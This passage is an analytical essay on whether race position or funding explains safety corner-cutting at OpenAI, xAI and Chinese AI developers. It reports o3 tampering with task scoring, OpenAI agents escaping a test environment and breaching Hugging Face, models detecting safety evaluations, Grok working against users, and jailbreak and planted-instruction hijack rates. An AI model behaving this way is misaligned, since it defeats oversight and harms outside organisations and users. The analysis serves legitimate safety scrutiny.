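- **Fine-tuning tests** retrain a copy of the model on specialist material to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. They need custom data, computing power and outside experts.
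- **Expert red-teaming** means that specialists try to make the model do something harmful. More computers do not make the specialists think faster.
- **Laboratory studies** examine how much a model helps with practical biology. They move at the speed of laboratory work.

Automation can save a lot of time on some tests. For one biology test in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI compared its models' answers to questions about faulty laboratory procedures with those of 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI can reuse the scientists' scores for later models without asking them to retake the test.

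But automated tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI said that another of its biology tests was close to saturation, meaning that models were scoring too well for it to reveal much more. It also said that, according to several tests, its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. A developer most needs slow tests with human experts at that point, because a small measurement error could lead it to misjudge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

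According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had done fine-tuning tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard required such tests and that it followed best practice. It did do some special training for o3's tests, including making a version that would not refuse dangerous requests. Testing that version shows what a user could get by defeating the model's refusals, but not what an attacker could add by training the model on specialist data.

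Another complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through development, and then kept changing the model. For o3, OpenAI ran automated tests on checkpoints and again on the versions it planned to launch. Outside testing was slower and did not always cover the final version. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own, spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint is probably fine if late training only changes the model's tone, but if late training makes the model better at using tools, the test could underestimate its ability to hack.

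METR found one serious problem with o3 in fifteen days. When asked to make a program run faster, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. METR said it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting it act, as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected more effort to produce higher scores. A short test of dangerous capabilities tends to make a model look safer than it is, because the testers stop before they have found the best way to use it.

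OpenAI has a good answer for the tests it had automated but a poor one for the rest. It seems to have kept its 2024 commitment to allow more time with some testers but not others. METR had about two weeks, compared with the one week OpenAI spent on GPT-4o, but the newspaper's sources said other testers had less than a week.

### The clause about rivals

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity needs safeguards against severe harm before release. OpenAI added that it may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a High or more capable system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and could then make the change only if it:

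- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledged the change publicly, and
- kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to show this.

The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents less harm by guarding its own. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but OpenAI said it included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

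The conditions do limit OpenAI, but they limit it least when a rival has been most reckless. OpenAI can easily have stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none. Such a rival has also raised the existing danger so much that another poorly guarded model may seem to add little. OpenAI would judge the added risk itself, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Polborn's model, in which the most reckless player determines how far everyone can go, describes a similar danger.

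The clause is close to claim (b), because it matters only if a rival is capable enough to release a dangerous system. A developer two years ahead could never use it. But the clause depends on what the rival does, not how near it is, so a cautious company could catch up with OpenAI without triggering it. This fits Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where the rival's last move mattered more than position.

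OpenAI once had nearly the opposite policy. Its charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, under which it would stop competing with a rival that came closer to safely building AGI and help it instead. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he led Anthropic, made this clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to his notes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. This is good evidence for the funding explanation, because an investor's terms weakened a safety promise years before any rival was close.

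In the same revision, OpenAI changed its testing rules to suit faster releases. Every model the framework covers must undergo automated tests before release. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for slower "deep dives" with experts, but it may clear a model without one if the model stays below the warning levels on the automated tests. In its post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

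### The "code red" and a disputed safeguard

In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI declared a "code red". This suggests that its managers thought they were losing their lead, which is the first step in claim (b). It does not show that they cut corners, because a company can tell its staff to improve a product quickly without changing its safety tests. Google's code red three years earlier is stronger evidence of cutting corners, since Google also said in writing that it would accept more risk and then overruled its reviewers.

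The dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex began two months later and concerns one row of a table in the 2025 framework. For models with High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI listed safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. In the next column, OpenAI described one of the risks as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A reader could take that phrase to mean that only models with such autonomy need the safeguards, but the list of safeguards contains no such condition.

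The timing fits claim (b), although a lapse two months after a code red could have many causes. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly put these safeguards in place, this time because its models had attacked another company.

### The August 2026 pause

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing them. They also reached other organisations' systems.

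OpenAI had missed several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on the company's own technical report, reports that in May an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

The New York Times viewed messages in which two employees warned top executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the opening of the article, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The workers said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. If their account is right, this is the clearest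 case of OpenAI putting a release date ahead of safety, because the executives knew about the concern and gave the schedule as their reason. It is unclear from this account whether they were worried about rivals, investors or something else.

After the attack, OpenAI slowed down. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or reaching the internet in research systems, then restored this access case by case. On 8 August, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some work on an upcoming model, Astra, because the model was much better at cybersecurity tasks than expected safeguards allowed for.

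Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It now required stricter isolation for risky work and had expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

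These steps count against claim (b). In August 2026, Anthropic was also near the front and Google was about to catch up, yet OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a bigger sacrifice than a two-week pause.

But OpenAI's rules already required part of this restraint. In the 2025 framework, it had promised to halt development of any model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability until it had specified good enough safeguards. By 7 August, it had concluded that Astra might have reached that level. It then continued some Astra training and evaluation under the new security requirements and kept many other tasks paused. The August steps are therefore better evidence that OpenAI followed a rule that slowed its work than that it did more than its rules required.

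The slowdown also delayed Astra only briefly, and OpenAI had released it as GPT-6 Astra by 9 September. In a letter to Altman that day, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures, and that changes had made the new model harder to audit and more prone to deception. His concerns rest on those reports and are not findings.

Outside experts gave the new measures qualified approval. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought they would probably stop the current generation of agents from causing harm if OpenAI carried them out well. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was less impressed: "Pacing buys time, not safety." Both comments appear in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

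OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not think the problem was solved either. Days after Astra's release, he wrote that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Others in the industry were also calling for a slower pace at the time. Pachocki's warning matters because he helps decide how fast OpenAI goes, but "for much longer" leaves room to continue at full speed for a while.

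### Shrinking lead, fundraising or cheaper tests

OpenAI's testing times fell most between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before that model's release, which came shortly before o3's.

| Model | OpenAI's position | Reported time for safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Well ahead | Up to six months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Near the front, with closer rivals | One week for tests of catastrophic risks |
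| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Ahead of Google | One week for METR |
| o3 (April 2025) | Google had just taken first place | Days for some testers, 15 days for METR |

The times come from different groups doing different work, so small differences between them mean little, but the fall from six months to about a week is too large to dismiss.

Automation explains part of the shorter testing time, since running an old set of questions on a new model should take much less time than writing the questions did. But automation alone would not have made the work less thorough, and several testers said that it had become so. OpenAI also automated partly because it was in a hurry and wanted tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

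The need for money fits the timing less well. OpenAI gave GPT-4 its long tests during roughly the same months in which it secured $10 billion from Microsoft, so it could be patient while raising money. Perhaps that was possible because investors had no better company to back. By April 2025 OpenAI was valued at $300 billion and had many competitors that an investor who disliked its progress could back instead. If so, fundraising made OpenAI hurry mainly because its lead had shrunk. Google had also hurried in early 2023 without needing money from outside investors.

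A shrinking lead is the best single explanation for the change between 2023 and 2025, but it fits only roughly. The tester METR had about a week with GPT-4.5 and 15 days with o3, so it got more time after OpenAI lost first place to Google. One tester's schedule could easily be an accident of planning, but if managers were adjusting their caution to the size of the lead, METR should have had less time with o3.

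By April 2025 OpenAI had also just fallen behind, so it was no longer strictly a leader with a shrinking lead, and claims (a) and (b) predict the same haste with o3. GPT-4o is the cleaner test of claim (b), but the evidence that OpenAI timed that release in response to Google is a court allegation.

None of the three explanations accounts for the pause in 2026. OpenAI's rivals had not fallen back, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its new monitoring made safety work more expensive. But the danger had changed. The attack on Hugging Face made it much harder for OpenAI's managers to ignore how badly a disaster could hurt their own company. Two employees had warned them months earlier, but the managers had kept to the schedule.

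## xAI: still behind after a change of owner

xAI changed owners while staying behind on most measures, whereas Google, Meta and OpenAI changed position while keeping the same type of funding. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in an all-stock deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to AgentWiki's *xAI and Grok*. Only the funding explanation predicts that xAI's conduct would change after the deal.

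Being bought by SpaceX changed xAI's funding less than it might seem. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, xAI had already bought the social network X in March 2025, so it had an established business before the deal. SpaceX had listed its shares by July 2026, so xAI, which now also operates as SpaceXAI, went from a private company to a division of a public one in about five months.

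### How far behind it was

xAI has been near the front at times. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model set benchmark records, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports. A year later it was clearly behind. In the week that xAI launched Grok 4.5, Musk wrote that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", a remark quoted in *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026).

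xAI then caught up quickly. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Grok 4.5 scored 56 and its successor, Grok 4.6, scored 61 in August, compared with 62 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). These scores are higher than those of newer models in October, so Artificial Analysis has probably changed the test since. xAI left Claude Opus 5 out of that comparison, although Opus 5 beat Grok 4.6 on most of the benchmarks in xAI's model card. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 tied for first on a separate index of how well models carry out multi-step tasks.

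In September, Grok 4.7 trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 46% to 52% on one coding benchmark and by 38% to 58% on long command-line tasks, but beat it on legal work and electrical engineering. Two months later, Musk said that the next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). At the time, Grok 4.8 was unfinished and had only just entered reinforcement learning.

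For most of 2026, xAI was behind but close enough to catch up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a developer in that position may gamble.

### Grok 4 and its late model card

xAI grew fast. In a data disclosure attached to its safety framework, xAI (2025) dates the start of training for its first model to about August 2023, five months after the company's founding. It began training Grok 3 and Grok 4 about a year after that.

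Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasts the missing safety report with Musk's warning that AI is more "dangerous than nukes". xAI claimed to have tested the model internally. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the launch.

The card shows why the delay mattered. xAI called biology its area of highest concern because Grok 4 correctly answered 60% of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. But it reported results for the versions "now available to our customers", so the card does not show which safeguards protected the model on launch day.

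This is only partly a case of corner-cutting, because xAI had no practice of publishing cards promptly, and its Seoul summit promises, like Google's, set no deadline for reporting. The timing also fits claim (a) badly, since xAI skipped the card when it was near the top. But xAI may have planned the release while it was still behind, as Google may have done with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

xAI published cards for two more models that autumn. They did not settle doubts about its products. In the Grok 4 card, xAI had reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests. But when the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested Grok's app, its website and its account on X, it found "failing content moderation" and poor age checks. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which it last updated the month before the merger, rates Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Grok can generate images and video,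 and its replies on X are public, so harmful output can spread quickly. A test of whether the underlying model refuses typed requests misses much of that danger.

### Model cards under SpaceX

If the merger made xAI less careful, the change did not appear at once. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) examines loss of control in more depth than the Grok 4 card. xAI ran an automated audit, in which software turns handwritten scenarios into detailed situations that pressure the model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 worked against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4. xAI also let unnamed outside evaluators check an early version for deception and gaps in its refusals.

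The April card also contained two poor results. On the AgentDojo test, instructions planted by an attacker hijacked Grok 4.20 in 33% of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4. On AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, Grok 4.20 failed to refuse 30% of the time, compared with 14% for Grok 4. The comparison may be unfair, because Grok 4 had standing instructions that helped it resist and xAI does not say whether Grok 4.20 had them too. xAI reported neither test in its cards for the next two models.

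The purpose of the cards changed as well. In April xAI wrote that it was assessing Grok 4.20's "safety profile". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, gives its "primary purpose" as detailing the model's capabilities. It has sections on weapons, hacking and self-harm, but no alignment audit and no mention of outside safety testers. xAI also presented Grok 4.5's ability to help develop new AI models as a selling point, while Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon treats the same ability as a possible danger.

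xAI seems to have put together some of this material in a hurry. In SpaceXAI's revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the scores on a web-search test are identical to those on an unrelated database test, 38.4% for Grok and 40.7% for a rival. The original card gave both models about 85% on the search test, so someone probably copied the wrong figures.

Grok 4.6 came with a better model card, dated the day of the launch. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that outside evaluators tested the model's hacking ability without its safeguards and confirmed the company's internal results. It names Scale AI as the source of one result on refusing help with radiological and nuclear weapons. It also discloses that some scores got worse, including the rate of dishonesty under pressure, which rose from 0.67% to 1.90%. Five days later xAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm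 and honesty. Correcting them openly was good practice, though the errors are another sign of haste.

In September xAI made large safety claims for Grok 4.7, including "an entirely new safeguard stack". But SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) has only two paragraphs on safety and no link to a model card. xAI's *Trust & Safety* webpage states that the company publishes a detailed model card for each of its frontier models. If it never published one for Grok 4.7, it broke that promise.

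| Model | Owner | Position at release | Model card | Outside safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Independent | Near the top | More than a month late | Hacking, testers unnamed |
| Grok 4.20 (March 2026) | SpaceX | Probably behind | About four weeks late | Refusals and deception, testers unnamed |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | SpaceX, listed | Behind | Six days late | None mentioned |
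| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | SpaceX, listed | Close behind | Dated launch day | Hacking, testers unnamed; one test by Scale AI |
| Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | SpaceX, listed | Behind on most tests | No link in the launch post | None mentioned |

The four-week figure for Grok 4.20 depends on a launch date of 10 March, which comes from AI CERTs, a training company's website. The six-day figure for Grok 4.5 is counted from its launch on 8 July, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

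Legal requirements may explain some of these dates better than funding or race position. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives 14 July as the planned date for putting that model on the EU market, which is also the date on the card. xAI may have been working to a European schedule instead of its own launch date. The US government may also account for some of the testing. According to gentic.news, xAI agreed in May to give it early models to test before release, so officials could be among the unnamed evaluators of Grok 4.6.

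### A safety framework without numbers

xAI also rewrote its safety framework after the merger. The version from December 2025 contained two numerical limits for releasing a model:

- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

The limit on lying was lax, since Grok 4 had already met it in August 2025 with a dishonesty rate of 43%. But outsiders could at least compare a limit of this kind with a published score.

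In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) dropped both numbers and promised to release a model only if it judged the risks "acceptable". Two months later, in the Grok 4.6 card, it reported that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry was below the framework's safety thresholds, but the framework does not contain those thresholds.

In other respects xAI tightened the rules. It added harmful manipulation to the main risks and promised to plan its security against state-backed attackers, where it had previously claimed only to stop thieves without state backing. In December it had also allowed itself to release a model whose benefits outweighed the risk identified by a benchmark. The June framework has no such exception, but xAI has little need for one because it decides for itself what is acceptable.

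Removing the numbers was a retreat, but SpaceX is hard to blame for it. The merger fell between two revisions that xAI had legal reasons to make anyway. xAI wrote the December version to comply with California's new law and took much of the June version's structure from the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

### Musk's views, a young company and its safety staff

Musk's dislike of restrictions on what a chatbot may say could explain part of xAI's record, regardless of the company's owner or its position in the race. He promotes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". xAI admitted in 2025 that earlier versions had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity", and in 2026 it advertised "non-intrusive safeguards". A preference for fewer restrictions fits Common Sense Media's findings on moderation better than race pressure does, because a permissive chatbot is not necessarily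 quicker to build. That preference doesn't explain a late model card, because a model card doesn't limit what users can do.

Inexperience better explains the delay in publishing the Grok 4 card. xAI was little more than two years old, and a company's first safety report takes longer to write than later ones. Its reporting delays shrank from more than a month to nothing by August 2026, which is consistent with its staff learning. But inexperience cannot explain why xAI audited Grok 4.20 for sabotage and then published no such audit for Grok 4.5.

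A small safety team could explain almost everything, including the errors and the missing tests, but too little is public to judge. xAI had more than 1,200 employees in 2025, according to *xAI (company)*, but neither framework says how many work on safety. Without figures from before and after February 2026, outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX expanded the team, cut it or kept it the same size.

### One person on both sides of the merger

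The funding explanation depends on both where a developer's money comes from and what its owner wants. The merger changed the source of xAI's money, but Musk ran xAI before it and has run SpaceX throughout. So even if xAI's conduct had stayed exactly the same, the case couldn't show that ownership is irrelevant, because the same person was still in charge.

The change of owner could still show that the source of money matters even when the same person is in charge, and there is some evidence that it does. Just after SpaceX listed its shares, xAI published its first model card whose stated purpose was to report capabilities. Public shareholders might well prefer good benchmark scores to an alignment audit, as the amoral drift argument predicts. But xAI had also just acquired Cursor, a maker of coding tools, and was selling mainly to programmers and businesses, who want to know what a model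 can do. Grok 4.5 was also probably the first model that xAI developed mostly under SpaceX, since its initial training used data up to January 2026. Because the listing, the new customers and the new owner's influence on development all coincided with this release, it is hard to tell which of them explains the card's focus on capabilities.

The optimistic version of the funding explanation gets less support. Musk said Grok 4.8 took a long time to develop partly because xAI rewrote its training software, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Like Meta after Llama 4, xAI was able to wait while it was behind, and it used at least some of the time to improve its engineering.

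Race position does not explain xAI's record much better than funding source does. xAI was quickest to publish a card in August, when it was closest to the leader, which fits claim (a). But a month later, when its position was similar, it launched a model without linking to a card. With so few releases, neither case is strong evidence on its own.

SpaceX's ownership may also have reduced how much xAI loses when a rival wins. Sacra lists renting out computing power among xAI's sources of income. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) names Google and Anthropic as customers, though the news site that published it appears to use AI reporters. Musk said in July that he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that badly hurt it. If Anthropic's success brings SpaceX more rent, xAI has less enmity towards the leader than an ordinary laggard would, so under the race models it should take fewer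 risks to catch up.

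## Chinese developers: similar positions, different owners

Four Chinese developers trail the American leaders by some months and have different backers. A hedge fund has paid for DeepSeek, the conglomerate Alibaba pays for the Qwen models, and Moonshot depends on private investors. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The funding explanation predicts that the four developers treat safety differently, and its optimistic version predicts that Alibaba is the most patient. The position explanation predicts that all four behave much alike.

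Some of these developers do not fit neatly into one financial type. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has raised billions, so it may no longer depend on one patient owner. By mid-July 2026 the stock market valued Zhipu at $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, which puts it under at least as much pressure to grow as a typical independent lab.

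DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have published no safety frameworks, so they have few safety commitments that they could break. This section therefore compares how much safety work each company does and discloses, which is not quite the same as corner-cutting.

### How far behind they are

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

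Estimates for a single model depend heavily on who picks the tests. DeepSeek's published results make its V4 Pro model look about two months behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, got a much larger figure. CAISI (2026) treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

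1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's overall capability and found that V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On one public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 96% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 99%. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so its estimate is probably the more reliable one.

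Zhipu was somewhat closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an OpenAI model from December 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month later and beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June. The evidence for Qwen comes mainly from Alibaba, which claims that Qwen3.8 Max Preview is second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, NDTV reports. DeepSeek's example is a reason to discount that claim.

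All four developers were behind in mid-2026, but their positions were only roughly similar. Moonshot may have been only a month or two behind on some measures, while DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

### How a fast follower catches up

A fast follower reproduces the leader's capabilities some months later, often at lower cost, because the leader has already made the expensive discoveries. Once one company has released a model that reasons through hard problems, its rivals know that this is possible and can skip many approaches that would have failed. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants tougher measures against Chinese developers, so it has a reason to emphasise copying over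 original work.

A follower can use distillation to copy only what the leader's model outputs, and American developers block many requests for help with hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that this is why Kimi K3 did well in general rankings but much worse at cyberattacks.

Fast following also complicates claim (a), which assumes that a laggard is unhappy with its position. A company that plans to sell a cheaper version of last winter's best model is roughly where it wants to be at six months behind, so under performance-feedback theory, it has little reason to take risks. But its product loses value whenever the leader releases a better model, so it could lose a good share of its sales if it spent two extra months on testing.

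At least one DeepSeek employee feels pressure from the race. In a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), the engineer Liu Shengyu wrote that if he slowed the work down, other companies' models would end his career anyway, and concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." A firm in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model reasons the same way when it races for a prize that isn't worth the danger. But Liu was writing about his own job, so his post isn't evidence of how DeepSeek decides what to test.

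### What the developers publish

Chinese developers publish very little about safety, whoever owns them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including these four. SemiAnalysis could match safety results to only 31 of the models, and nine of those had results available by launch day. The 3.6% figure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a company that releases one model in ten sizes may reasonably test only the largest, and companies may have run tests they kept private.

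Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute compared three of the four companies directly in July 2026.

| Developer | Main funding | Estimated lag in 2026 | Published tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund, later other funding | About 8 months (V4 Pro) | None for V4 | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba | Parent's other businesses | No independent estimate | None for Qwen 3.5 Max | D- (0.87) |
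| Zhipu | Public shareholders | About 6 months (GLM-5.2) | No details for GLM-5 | D- (0.88) |
| Moonshot | Private investors | Small in general rankings, larger in hacking (Kimi K3) | Not reviewed | Not graded |

Alibaba and Zhipu have almost opposite finances but almost identical scores. This counts against the optimistic funding explanation, since a rich parent company could easily pay for a few safety tests and a report. Despite the similar scores, the reviewers found Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the three to answer their survey. They praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendencies to misbehave and for properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

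Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, DeepSeek had fallen from D to F and Zhipu from D to D-, while Alibaba had stayed at D-. Zhipu listed its shares between the two editions, but its decline while Alibaba, a conglomerate, held steady is only weak support for the funding explanation, because a third of a grade is such a small change.

Race position does not explain the missing frameworks either. Meta and xAI were also behind, but both publish a framework. The French lab Mistral was behind too, but it had no framework and got the lowest score of all nine companies (0.33).

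### How well the models resist misuse

Independent tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on what a company discloses. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the best known, a US government evaluation from September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey instructions that an attacker had planted. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

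The US commerce secretary used the results to announce that "American AI dominates", so readers may fairly question the study's motive. But a slight bias in the choice of tests would not explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

Zhipu did better the following summer. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. CAISI's other results were worse:

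- When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's software, without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.
- Zhipu had published no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

Zhipu may have worked harder on preventing hijacking, which harms its paying customers and could lose it business, than on making its model refuse to discuss dangerous biology, which protects everyone else. However, one model is weak evidence for this.

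CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters that Zhipu may apply to its online service, and tested the American models with such filters on. The comparison is unfair to Zhipu as a service provider, but running GLM-5.2 without those filters is the right way to test what a stranger could do with the downloaded model.

Moonshot's record is weaker. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint British and American tests in which the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The institutes published their results a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The interval was useful for outside testing, but nothing suggests Moonshot would have changed its plans if the results had been worse.

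The only test that covers Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot together comes from Holistic AI, a company that sells AI oversight tools. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports the company's late-2025 results. DeepSeek's model resisted 87% of jailbreaks, Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42%, and two Qwen models resisted 84% and 32%. The gap between the Qwen models, which come from the same conglomerate, was wider than the gap between DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, so resistance seems to depend more on the particular model than on its owner. A model from MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, resisted every attempt, as Anthropic's Claude did, which shows that a developer that trails the Americans can build a model that refuses reliably.

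Chinese institutions test models too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 study in which CAICT, a state-linked research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. CAICT anonymises most of its results, so readers can't use them to tell which owner's models are safer.

All these figures may make the models look safer than they are. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when someone is evaluating them. Apollo Research found the same with Meta's Muse Spark, so the problem affects safety testing in general.

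### Whether an open follower adds danger

All four developers release open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, so even a well-behaved model like GLM-5.2 offers no lasting protection.

A follower can argue that its model adds little danger when stronger ones already exist. OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its clause about rivals. The hacking tests give this argument some support. Given 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never built an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

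But the American models got those scores with their outer safeguards switched off, and the public can't use them that way. Before Kimi K3, the best open model for a criminal who wanted unrestricted help was GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. In one attempt out of ten, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No one was defending the simulated network, so a well-run company should be harder to break into. Still, Kimi K3 made unrestricted models noticeably more dangerous than they had been a month earlier.

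Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. A leading developer that restricts a dangerous skill such as hacking therefore mainly delays its spread. The delay would be about four months if hacking ability followed the same pattern, but Kimi K3's results suggest that it is longer.

Counting attacks leaves out the benefits of open release. Liu argues that everyone should have cheap access to the most advanced AI and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. If a company gives its weights away because of such a belief, it is not cutting corners, even if the result is dangerous. The same reasoning applies to Meta's Llama models.

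### Shared rules, scarce chips and the state

The four developers look more alike than the funding explanation predicts, but they have much more in common than their place in the race. Chinese law requires all of them to label AI-generated content and report incidents. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that such rules gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western companies on some indicators. Its reviewers later wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected regulation rather than leadership on safety. A company used to answering to officials may also report its tests to them and see no reason to publish a model card.

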